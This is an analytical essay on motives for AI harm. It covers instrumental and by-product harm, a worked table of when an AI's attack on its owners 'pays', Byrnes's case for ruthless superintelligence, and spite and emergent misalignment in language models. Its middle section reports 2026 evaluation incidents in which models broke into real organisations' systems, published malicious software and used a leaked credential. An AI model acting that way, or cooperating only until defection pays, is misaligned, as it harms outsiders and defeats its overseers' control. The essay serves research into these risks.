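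In a footnote, Bostrom observes that people might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources. These are reasons for different kinds of harm. If the AI disables the engineers who could switch it off, that is instrumental aggression, because its plan depends on stopping them. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that people left alive could also build a competing AI. If the AI covers farmland with solar panels and people starve, that is by-product harm, because the panels would have worked just as well had people been able to live without crops. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares describes people dying as a side effect while an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends.

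Yudkowsky's line about atoms is hard to classify, because taking a person's atoms means destroying the person. It probably shouldn't be read too literally. All human bodies together weigh less than a trillionth as much as the Earth, so rocks would be a better source for an AI that needed matter. People mainly take up land and sunlight, and they need temperatures within a narrow range.

Who would be in danger depends on whether an AI attacks people as threats or harms them as a side effect of something else. An AI that attacked only to prevent interference would have no reason to attack an isolated village with no computers, but the village would be as exposed as any city if the AI's activities changed the climate. Surrender might end an attack on people as threats, but it would not prevent harm caused by an AI building solar panels.

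Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere in the universe wouldn't be enough to make powerful machines leave humanity alone. They are replying to Frank Tipler, who thinks that abundance would be enough. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square metre hold about another 10⁸ joules. An indifferent agent would leave that energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than it gained.

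A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone might be between a billionth and a trillionth of its total, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion by perhaps a month. The commenter still thought that an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths. But if the estimates are anywhere near right, an AI that valued humanity's survival at even a tiny fraction of its resources might accept the delay, while a completely indifferent AI wouldn't.

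### When an attack pays

The fourth premise concerns protection, which could come from the system's goals or from circumstances that make hurting people a poor way to achieve them. Omohundro recommends both cooperative goals and laws and enforcement like those that usually restrain human sociopaths. Others expect circumstances to be enough. Mark Waser has argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade with people, but only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

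A small calculation shows where that point lies. Imagine an AI that runs a steelworks and values nothing except steel. If it cooperates with the owners, it expects to make *C* million tonnes over its working life. If it tries to seize the plant and the local power grid, it succeeds with probability *p* and makes *W*, or fails and makes *L*. The attack has the higher expected value when

pW + (1 − p)L > C, which means p > (C − L) / (W − L)

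Suppose *C* is 100 and *W* is 150, and *L* is 0 because the owners would scrap a system that rebelled. Attacking is then the better choice for the system only if its chance of success is above two thirds. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what each kind of protection does.

| Situation | C | W | L | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
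| Starting case | 100 | 150 | 0 | 67% |
| Owners promise the AI a second plant | 140 | 150 | 0 | 93% |
| Owners may scrap the AI anyway, at even odds | 50 | 150 | 0 | 33% |
| A failed attack costs it only a fifth of its output | 100 | 150 | 80 | 29% |
| Its goals count an attack on people as a loss of 30 | 100 | 120 | −30 | 87% |
| Its goals count an attack on people as a loss of 60 | 100 | 90 | −60 | Never |

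The prospect of being scrapped makes the AI more dangerous, even though it has no feelings about being scrapped, and better terms make it safer. But trade and punishment protect people only while an attack could well fail. If the AI grows stronger and its chance of success climbs from 5% to 95%, an attack becomes worthwhile in every row except the last, even though the AI's attitude to its owners hasn't changed. Bostrom warns that a machine could cooperate for years because cooperation served its goal, then turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

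When success is certain, only the weight the AI's own goals give to people can still prevent an attack, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. If seizing the grid were worth 500 instead of 150, the loss of 60 would no longer rule out the attack, and a 32% chance of success would be enough to make it worthwhile for the AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the same for limited concern in their model.

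By the same calculation, killing people merely for their resources might be a poor gamble. If an attack would add only a billionth to what the AI already had, and the AI would lose everything if it failed, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about one in a billion. An AI that hadn't yet secured its position would have more to gain from attacking, and more to lose. By-product harm doesn't have to meet this condition, because an AI that ruins a habitat by building quickly may not be taking a gamble.

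### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

The steelworks AI pursues only steel, whereas today's best-known AI systems learned mostly by predicting what people would write. Steven Byrnes (2026) builds an argument on that contrast in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Unless somebody invents new techniques, Byrnes expects ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies.

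An AI that can build up a company over several years or found a new science must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical ways it could do this. One is consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this because it rewards results. The system will use whatever works, so a goal of making someone happy can lead to drugging them, and a penalty for lying trains it to avoid getting caught rather than to stop lying.

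The other candidate is imitation, in which a system predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes believes language models get almost all their abilities this way. Since most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless, the models aren't either.

He accepts that current language models are not sociopaths, but this doesn't reassure him. He thinks that if they keep relying on imitation, they can't get far beyond human data and another kind of AI will overtake them. The alternative is that someone finds a way to push them further, which he thinks would require giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness in both cases.

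Commenters found several weak points in Byrnes's argument. One observed that humans are consequentialist enough to build civilisations and still aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and credits our evolved social instincts. He takes this as a sign that a solution probably exists, though nobody knows how to build it into a machine. Another commenter doubted that imitation and consequentialism cover all the options, because people also learn a great deal from things that surprise them, which involves neither copying nor seeking reward.

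A third criticism, about selection, is that faking decency could be harder for an AI than being decent if overseers can watch everything it does, read its activations and rerun situations to see what changes. One commenter thought that people who only pretended to care about their friends would soon lose friends. Byrnes replies that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can talk about a television character and the actor in successive sentences. He thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who mind doing it. He also worries that training against what overseers find in the activations would teach an AI to hide its thoughts.

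The strongest objection, though, is that a system could start as an imitator and keep its human-like values as it got better at pursuing goals. Developers could continue training its character alongside everything else. Byrnes answers that the influence of the original human data fades to almost nothing if a system learns from some measure of success for long enough. This is a claim about proportions that experiments could settle. A commenter who disagreed thought it more than 50% likely that continued character training would outweigh this effect, but was less sure about superintelligence.

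### How far imitation can go

Byrnes's argument relies on the premise that imitation can't take language models far beyond human data. One commenter objected that people invented writing, so a good enough imitator of people should be able to invent things too.

Byrnes has a stricter standard in mind, however. In replies to commenters, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity developed new sciences and technologies between 30,000 BC and today, but he thinks the models would not, because their discoveries would have to be stored in the text in front of them instead of in their weights.

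He compares this to asking people from a century before linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts. Each could leave notes, but nobody would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them. Proving a person's conjecture in a subject that people spent centuries building doesn't pass the sealed-box test.

Even if language models passed the test, Byrnes's conclusion could still hold. If developers got them that far by rewarding correct results, he could say that the developers had drawn on consequentialism, as he predicted someone would. The main question would then be whether such models are ruthless. Asked what would make him doubt his view, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused by a non-psychopathic model that had learned through reinforcement alone, with no human text. He would probably be confused by one whose written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.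 He would only "maybe" be confused by models getting results that were astronomically improbable for a model with pretraining alone.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Four incidents at the AI company Anthropic provide more direct evidence about ruthlessness. In cybersecurity exercises, its Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

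Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, not yet studied in the same depth, and reported that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and showed biased reasoning, tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

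The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine suspicious software, but the model used a credential leaked by one of those companies to enter its database. The model had also looked online for money to pay for something it needed to complete the task, which is much the same reason Omohundro expected his hypothetical chess robot to rob banks.

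The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. The investigators also replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the target was a live system on the public internet did stop it from publishing the software by the original route.

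Reminding the model which systems were part of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Its own recent activity seems to have led it to continue.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth were different. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model assumed it was allowed to attack. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. In the second, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it wasn't, and broke into neighbouring systems. It eventually stopped when it recognised the name of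 a real company, but this was partly luck, since it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for AI testing more than the models, because one outside partner had built all four exercises. Proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have corrected the reasoning that Anthropic found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

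Models that explained away evidence to keep going give Byrnes's account some support. Other findings fit it less well. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and more alignment training reduced them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has given the evaluation organisation METR access for an independent investigation.

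### Were the incidents aggression?

Under Anderson and Bushman's definition, an aggressor must believe that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. Someone who fires a gun in the sincere belief that it is a stage prop is not an aggressor, even if the shot injures someone. If the research model really thought it was inside a replica of the internet, its break-ins were the same kind of mistake. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was real but assumed that its task covered it, and almost never questioned that assumption.

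Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because its stated belief may not have been fully sincere. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that nobody outside would read the answer, and its activations showed weak signs of unspoken doubt. Even if it did suspect the truth, the security companies that installed its software were bystanders. It had meant the software for the fictional target and did not plan to gain anything if others installed it, so this looks like by-product harm. But it deliberately used a leaked credential to enter a company's database in search of the hidden text. If the model believed the company was real, and if unauthorised entry counts as harm, that step comes close to instrumental aggression. The evidence about its beliefs is too mixed to settle this, and "recklessness" seems the fairest word for the incidents as a group.

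None of these cases looks like reactive aggression. The research model did face the classic trigger, a blocked goal, when its target disappeared. Investigators replayed that moment with one change, which let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns in every replay, whereas a person lashing out in frustration would not usually stop just because they were allowed to quit.

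## Anger, revenge and spite as motives for harm

Permission to quit is enough to satisfy an agent that was only trying to finish a task, but not someone with a grievance against a particular person. What would satisfy someone with a grievance depends on their motive. Suppose a violinist loses a solo because a colleague falsely told the conductor that she drinks. When she finds out, she shouts at the colleague in the corridor. She could have any of four motives.

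| Motive | What the violinist wants | What would satisfy her |
|---|---|---|
| **Anger** | Better treatment from him | An apology she believes, and no more rumours |
| **Hatred** | Him gone, or unable to harm her | His departure, or the loss of his influence in the orchestra |
| **Vengefulness** | Him to suffer for what he did | A loss that feels equal to hers, ideally one she inflicts herself |
| **Spite without a grievance** | His plans to fail, whatever he has or hasn't done | Any failure of his, but only until his next plan |

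Vengefulness is a form of spite, because a vengeful person wants the wrongdoer thwarted for its own sake. In the last row, the violinist would want her colleague thwarted even if he had never mentioned her to the conductor.

Fischer, Halperin and colleagues (2018), in *Why We Hate*, trace the difference between anger and hatred to beliefs about the target. An angry person thinks the target can change, and usually calms down if that happens. A hater thinks the target is malicious by nature, so one decent act makes little difference. The hater wants to eliminate or destroy the target, though this may mean no more than cutting a parent out of one's life. People who seek revenge, they argue, want to make the target suffer as much as they did and to deter a repeat. Van Doorn (2018), in *Anger, Feelings of Revenge, and Hate*, adds that avengers are trying to restore their sense of self, which may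 be why they tend to want to do the harm themselves, while a hater may be content for someone else to do it.

Van Doorn acknowledged that researchers had yet to confirm these differences, but a more recent experiment partly confirms them. In *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger*, Dolan (2026) describes how Mitchell Landers, Aaron Sell and two colleagues studied 725 people in the United States and Britain. They asked some to think of a person they were very angry at but did not hate, and the others to think of the person they hated most in the world. The angry participants mostly wanted to confront the person, explain their side and get an apology. Those who thought of someone they hated preferred permanent distance or harm, and saw little use in apologies.

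The most hated person in someone's life has probably done worse things than the average target of anger, so part of the difference may come from the offence rather than the emotion. But interest in bargaining rose with the intensity of anger and fell with the intensity of hatred, which is hard to explain if hatred is simply strong anger. Self-reports of hatred are unreliable, though. Fischer and colleagues describe how Halperin asked 40 Israelis to recall an event in which they had felt hatred. All 40 said they never had, but some then described wanting to bomb a large Palestinian city.

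### Anger as bargaining

If an apology can end anger, anger may have evolved to get people the better treatment that an apology promises. Sell and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides have developed this idea into a theory based on the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight one person gives another's welfare. For person X dealing with person Y, it is the lowest ratio of X's gain to Y's loss at which X will impose the loss. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ratio of 1/2. Someone with that ratio would impose a loss of 2 to gain 1, but not a loss of 9 to gain 4. If the ratio is zero, X ignores Y's welfare. If it is negative, as it can be towards enemies, X will accept a loss to make Y worse off.

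On this theory, you get angry when someone's conduct shows that they put less weight on your welfare, relative to their own, than you feel entitled to. Anger then pushes you to make them put more weight on it, by threatening to harm them or to stop helping them. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger* gives the example of a friend who ruins your silk scarf. You would probably feel little or no anger if she used it as a tourniquet to stop her child bleeding to death, but you might be furious if she used it to wipe ketchup off her face because the napkins were out of reach, even though the scarf is equally ruined.

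Sell and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in 23 experiments across six cultures, including the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Participants judged that anger would be stronger when the harm was large, when the offender gained little, and when the offender knew whom he was harming. The excuses offenders favoured matched these triggers: the damage was small, they really needed it, or they didn't know whose it was. Because participants judged written scenarios, the experiments test people's understanding of anger more directly than anger itself.

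Angry behavior also closely resembles negotiation. Sell and colleagues observe that an angry person's aggression typically starts with signals such as a raised voice, escalates mainly if the other person fights back, and fades if the other person backs down. A sincere apology can end the conflict even without compensation.

In an earlier study, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) found that stronger men and more attractive women were more prone to anger and felt entitled to better treatment. They had expected this because strength and attractiveness would have given our ancestors more bargaining power. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* notes that the participants were American college students, but that strength also predicted anger among Aka hunter-gatherers. These are correlations, and strong men may simply have learned that getting angry works.

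The stronger men and more attractive women were also more supportive of using military force, which is harder to explain as calculation because their own strength or looks could make no difference there. UC Santa Barbara, where the researchers worked, described anger as a "nonconscious bargaining system". The gap between what a motive is for and what the person wants seems even wider in revenge.

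### Revenge as deterrence

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that people have an evolved system for revenge whose function is to deter attacks. Suppose an attack benefits the aggressor by 2 units and harms the victim by 1. If she retaliates and harms him by more than 2, he ends up worse off than if he had not attacked. But this protects her later only if he expects her to retaliate again. Onlookers can also learn to expect retaliation from her, which would have been valuable in small groups without police or courts.

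There is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation restrains people. In a 1977 experiment, students who had received insulting reviews of their essays came back a day later and gave what they thought were electric shocks to the reviewer. Those who expected to swap places afterwards chose weaker shocks. Results from economic games are consistent with this. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Players offer about 28% on average. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, in which case both get nothing, and the average offer is about 40%.

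Reputation also seems to matter. When two men argued in the street, the presence of a third person doubled the likelihood of violence, though not every experiment finds that an audience increases retaliation. McCullough and colleagues also cite a survey of 186 societies, which found that 90% either practised blood feuds or individual retaliation, or had replaced them with formal judgment by outlawing them.

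Revenge may provoke retaliation. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a companion system for forgiveness, which depends on how valuable the relationship is and how likely the offender is to do harm again. If the violinist expects to play quartets with her colleague for another ten years, she has more reason to let the rumour go than she would with a stranger.

In his reply to their article, Sell argues that hatred evolved for a different purpose, to deal with people whose existence or success leaves the hater worse off, whatever they think of the hater. A person may hate a rival who admires them, or even someone they have harmed, because that person is now likely to retaliate or tell others. Sell also expects weaker people to hate where stronger people would get angry, because weaker people have less to bargain with and may do better to wait for an opportunity.

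Other critics doubt that humans evolved a dedicated revenge system. Tyler Wereha and Timothy Racine object that McCullough and colleagues neglect development, since each generation has to work out for itself how to deal with exploitation. This objection matters less here than it might seem, because a person can come to want revenge for its own sake whether the tendency was inherited or learned.

### Why the threat has to be real

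Deterrence alone doesn't explain why people would need to want revenge, since they could threaten it whenever threats were useful. The economist Robert Frank proposed an explanation in *Passions Within Reason*: emotions act as commitment devices. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* introduces the idea with a puzzle from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats. A kidnapper would like to release his victim, but is afraid she will go to the police. She promises not to, and probably means it, but once she is free she will lose nothing by breaking the promise. He knows this, so her promise doesn't help either of them.

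Threats raise the same difficulty. If a flour supplier could cheat a baker of £500 and suing would cost the baker £2,000, a cool-headed baker wouldn't sue, and a supplier who knew this could cheat him without much risk. But if the baker is known for flying into a rage and suing regardless, the supplier probably won't cheat him. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's view that anger prompts people to punish a cheat however much they lose by doing so.

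The baker's temper protects him only if he would actually sue. If he valued suing only as a way to avoid losing £500, he would give up as soon as he saw the lawyer's estimate. So the disposition is useful because he doesn't treat it as a tool. It is instrumental in origin, since it exists because of what it achieves, but the angry baker wants the supplier punished for what he did, as an end in itself. Like the man who secretly slashed his neighbour's tyres, he might sue even if it could deter nobody.

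*Credible Threats* (2025) derives people's commitment to carrying out threats from anger and frustration, whereas Schelling's work on threats largely assumed that people could commit themselves. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) provides some experimental support. Players in the experiment received a written threat with a picture of a face. An angry face drew higher offers than a neutral one when the threat backed a demand for 70% of the money, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, where the threat was already believable.

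Real anger has drawbacks as a bargaining tool, however. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* reports that showing anger tends to win concessions, whereas feeling angry leads to worse results. Angry faces would lose their effect if everyone faked them, even though faking anger would seem best for each bargainer. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's theory and ask how much of the theory holds without it.

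### Revenge that deters no one

People sometimes take revenge when it can't deter anyone, as we would expect if they want revenge for its own sake. Drivers chase and threaten strangers they will never meet again. In the ultimatum game, people turn down low offers even when they play only once and refusing leaves them with nothing.

In a 2002 experiment that McCullough and colleagues discuss, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed the usual strategic reasons for punishment. Players could keep their money or put it into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and shared out equally. The group earned the most if everybody contributed, but each player earned more by keeping the money and still taking a share of the pool. Players could also pay to reduce someone else's earnings. They did this to people who contributed little, even though the groups changed after every round and the punisher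 would not benefit if those people contributed more later.

Fehr and Gächter called this altruism, because the miser's future partners would benefit. McCullough and colleagues think it was revenge. If people punished to help future partners, they should stop near the end of the experiment, when hardly any are left, but several studies have found that they don't. In a later experiment by Carpenter and Matthews, 90% of participants did not punish anyone outside their own group, and participants spent about seven times as much on punishing misers inside their group as on punishing those outside it. That looks more like a response to personal injury than concern for others, though an earlier experiment by the same researchers found little difference between punishment inside and outside the group.

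In a 2019 review, Joshua Jackson and colleagues concluded that deterrence may be among the least influential of the immediate causes of revenge. People mention deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it prevents another. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection.

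McCullough and colleagues argue that a system which evolved among people who met repeatedly will misfire among strangers. They define revenge as harm produced by a system that evolved to deter, so pointless revenge doesn't easily count against their theory. The philosopher Jon Elster instead defined revenge by its aim, as an attempt to make people suffer because they made the avenger suffer. The two definitions are compatible, because a desire to make someone suffer can come from a system that evolved to deter.

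### Spite in artificial agents

Training, like evolution, might turn a useful tactic into something an agent wants for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) examine this possibility in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the worst outcomes AI might bring about. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The definition doesn't require anger or any other feeling, so it can apply to AI systems as well as people.

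They distinguish three forms:

- **Generalised spite** is a wish to frustrate others in general. In people, an unconditional wish to impose large costs on others is rare.
- **Vengefulness**, or retributivism, is a wish to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. It is ubiquitous in people.
- **Group-specific spite** is a wish to harm members of a particular group. Macé and colleagues think it has played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

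Punishment can be a means to another end, as when an AI fines a late supplier so that future deliveries arrive on time, so punishing doesn't by itself make an agent spiteful. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect preferences to last. An agent can change a tactic that stops working, but it will generally try to preserve its preferences.

### Dividing 100 between two agents

Spite can make a fight more likely even when both sides would lose by it in material terms. Imagine two AI agents, acting for rival firms, that must divide 100 tonnes of grain. If they fail to agree, they fight. The fight destroys 40 tonnes, and each agent has an even chance of taking the remaining 60. Each agent's utility is

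U = own share − λ × the other's share

where λ measures spite. An agent with λ = 0 doesn't care what the other gets, while an agent with λ = 1 would give up nearly a tonne to deprive the other of one. (In the terms that Sell and colleagues use, λ is a welfare tradeoff ratio with its sign reversed.)

If an agent fights, it gets a utility of 60 half the time and −60λ the other half, which averages 30 − 30λ. If it accepts a share *x*, it gets *x* − λ(100 − *x*). Accepting is at least as good as fighting when

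x ≥ (30 + 70λ) / (1 + λ)

| λ for both agents | Least that each will accept | Shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 38 to 62 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 2 | 56.7 | None |

Each agent loses an average of 20 tonnes by fighting instead of splitting evenly. At λ = 1, its pleasure at the other's loss exactly makes up for its own. Above 1, the pleasure outweighs the loss, so no division can satisfy both agents. Macé and colleagues point to this effect and also note that spite makes winning more rewarding because the other side ends up with less. At λ = 1, the difference in utility between winning and losing is 120, twice what it is at λ = 0.

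Milder spite is dangerous mainly because agents don't know each other's limits. If one agent offers 40 tonnes, a counterpart with λ = 0 or 0.25 will accept, but one with λ = 0.5 will fight. If agents are vengeful, λ also depends on what the other side seems to have done. Two agents that start at λ = 0 could agree on any split from 30 to 70. If each concludes from a garbled message that the other has cheated, and λ rises to 2 for both, no split will be acceptable to both.

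When only one agent is spiteful, the two can still reach a deal. An agent with λ = 3 insists on at least 60 tonnes, but an indifferent counterpart would rather take the remaining 40 than fight. In general, the two minimum demands add up to no more than 100 tonnes as long as the product of the two λs is no more than 1. An agent with λ = 0 can therefore always make peace, however spiteful the other is, but it may have to accept as little as 30 tonnes.

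### Four ways training could produce spite

The first route that Macé and colleagues describe, **spite as a commitment device**, relies on that advantage over an indifferent counterpart. Training could favour a spiteful agent because others give in to it, believing it will accept large losses in a conflict.

Suppose the agents in the grain example always settle halfway between their limits. An agent with λ = 3 then gets 65 tonnes when it bargains with an indifferent agent, where a second indifferent agent would have got 50. But two agents with λ = 3 fight and average 30 each, slightly less than the 35 that an indifferent agent gets from a spiteful one. If the developers paired agents at random and kept those that collected the most grain, spite would spread until three quarters of the agents had it. Everyone would then average 38.75 tonnes, instead of the 50 they would get if none were spiteful.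 Spite spreads this way only if agents can tell who is spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite game-theoretic models in which selection doesn't favour such preferences when others can't observe them.

The second route is **spite as a proxy for reward**, which doesn't require anyone else to know about the spite. If developers run ten trading agents in a simulated market and keep only the one that finishes with the most money, an agent can improve its rank by earning more or by ruining its competitors. After enough rounds, the surviving agents might have learned to want their rivals to fail, and might still want this when they are supposed to be working together. Judging each agent by its earnings rather than its rank would weaken this pressure.

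An AI could also acquire spite by **imitating people**. If its training examples come from a person who often retaliates without gaining anything, acquiring a wish to retaliate may be the simplest way for the AI to reproduce that behavior. Some examples could teach spite even though the people in them feel none. Negotiators, for instance, often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, so they may fight over things they could have shared. How far language models have picked up such patterns is an empirical question.

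Finally, spite could come from **faulty generalisation**, in which an agent learns something that works in training and applies it where it doesn't belong. Macé and colleagues give the example of a "grim trigger", a policy of cooperating until the other side defects and then punishing it for ever. If every agent in training has this policy, they all cooperate and never punish each other, so training doesn't select against the policy's harshness. The punishment would appear only after release, perhaps the first time another system missed a payment by accident. A network might also learn a plain wish to punish more easily than a calculation of how much punishment is useful.

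Human vengefulness may have generalised badly in a similar way. Deterrence might explain why people want to hit back, but it hardly explains the belief, found in several religions, that sinners deserve eternal torment. The case for the four routes in AI rests mostly on game theory and analogies like this one, and Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how training will shape an AI's eventual goals.

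## Whether language models inherit human patterns of enmity

Imitation of people is one of the routes by which Macé and colleagues think an AI could become spiteful. Language models, which learn from human writing, are the obvious place to look for it. The claim that they have inherited human enmity has four steps:

1. Human text contains enmity scripts.
2. Models learn these scripts in pretraining.
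3. The assistant character can draw on them, as the villains in its stories do.
4. Real events in a conversation or task can set them off, without anyone asking for hostility.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third and fourth are harder to establish, and evidence for the last has to come from cases where a model is hostile without being asked to be.

### Four boys in a simulated school

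*"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether a language model can distinguish reactive from instrumental aggression. Fu had DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, play four eight-year-old boys. Alex is reactively aggressive, Bailey is instrumentally aggressive, Casey is both, and David is neither. Each boy had a written personality description and a few traits set on a scale from 0 to 1.

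Fu put each of them through eight scenarios with a classmate called Leo:

- Leo pushes the boy during an argument.
- The boy is hungry and has no money, and Leo comes back from the snack shop with food.
- Leo is shouting in pain.
- The boy and some friends lock Leo in a toilet stall and soak him with water.
- Leo bumps into the boy, who steps in a puddle and muddies his new shoes.
- The boy has eight packs of candy to share among a team of four that includes Leo.
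- A ball hits the boy in the back, and Leo is standing nearby, laughing.
- Leo leaves behind a pencil case that the boy has long wanted.

In each run, the boy reacted, Leo responded or the scene moved on, the boy acted, and then he reacted again or reflected. DeepSeek-V3 also played Leo. Each of the four boys went through every scenario three times for each of 20 random seeds, which made 1,920 runs in total. A language model then scored the text on 32 measures, most of them on a scale from 0 to 10. The scoring prompts did not mention the theory.

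| Average score | Alex (reactive) | Bailey (instrumental) | Casey (both) | David (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.32 | 1.36 | 5.27 | 1.33 |
| Retaliation | 7.43 | 0.62 | 7.58 | 0.08 |
| Affective empathy | 8.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 9.03 |
| Dominance | 7.15 | 7.52 | 8.38 | 1.37 |
| Selfishness | 5.98 | 6.87 | 8.22 | 1.05 |

Affective empathy means feeling what others feel. Bailey is as calm as David and not significantly more inclined to retaliate, but he is far more selfish and feels almost nothing for Leo. When Leo pushes him, Bailey straightens his shirt and watches. Alex's face goes hot and his hands close into fists.

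This is weaker evidence that the model has learned the distinction than it appears, because the prompts gave the boys the traits being measured. Alex's personality text described him as almost always thinking first that the other child did it on purpose, and he then scored 9.91 out of 10 for hostile attribution bias. Bailey's text described him as not lashing out in anger and not feeling other children's pain. Fu also set the boys' anger at 0.85 for Alex, 0.65 for Casey, 0.25 for Bailey and 0.15 for David, and their anger scores came out in the same order.

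Fu argues that blind scoring deals with this circularity, but it only keeps the scorer from reading the theory into the text. An actor whose script calls for a furious boy will seem furious even to a judge who hasn't read it, so the judge's rating can't show that the actor would have been furious without the script.

The traits that the prompts left out are more informative. Nothing in Alex's personality text makes him selfish or domineering, and in theory those traits belong to Bailey. Yet Alex scored almost as high as Bailey on dominance and not much lower on selfishness. Where the prompt gave no guidance, the model, or perhaps the scorer, treated the two boys as much the same, as teachers' ratings of real children often do. (Only the candy scenario measured dominance, so this rests on a small part of the experiment.)

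When researchers interviewed real children about the same eight scenarios, the children's answers adequately separated the kinds of aggression in only five, whereas the simulated boys differed in all eight. Fu suggests that the simulated boys' explicit personalities may exaggerate boundaries that are blurred in people, and that real children may also give interviewers the answers they think adults want.

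The experiment supports the second step in that DeepSeek-V3 can perform both kinds of aggression convincingly when told how, but it can perform David just as well.

### From villains to the assistant

Evidence for the third step comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Owain Evans, whose team at the research group TruthfulAI discovered it, described the work in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The team gave a well-behaved GPT model a small amount of extra training on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes. The trained model deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. Models trained this way put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party, and one wrote a story about going back in time to kill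 Einstein in his crib.

Evans's leading explanation is that training a model to write sabotaged code may change the character it plays. Generally malicious characters are familiar in human writing, which has hardly any who are kind and honest about everything except Python code. It may therefore be easier for the model to adopt a generally malicious character than to learn the narrow exception. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans considers the explanation incomplete because neural networks can also learn very specific habits without generalising from them.

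*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the internal structures that kept the model aligned. On this view, the model loses some of the restraint that post-training had added, rather than taking on a villain's character.

Another experiment by Evans's team is easier to explain by character than by erosion. The researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as his favourite soup and composer. Many people share any one of these tastes, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler, supplied his mother's name when asked, and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. Erosion could explain why a model stops refusing to say vile things, but it can't easily explain why the model would adopt a particular man's identity and biography.

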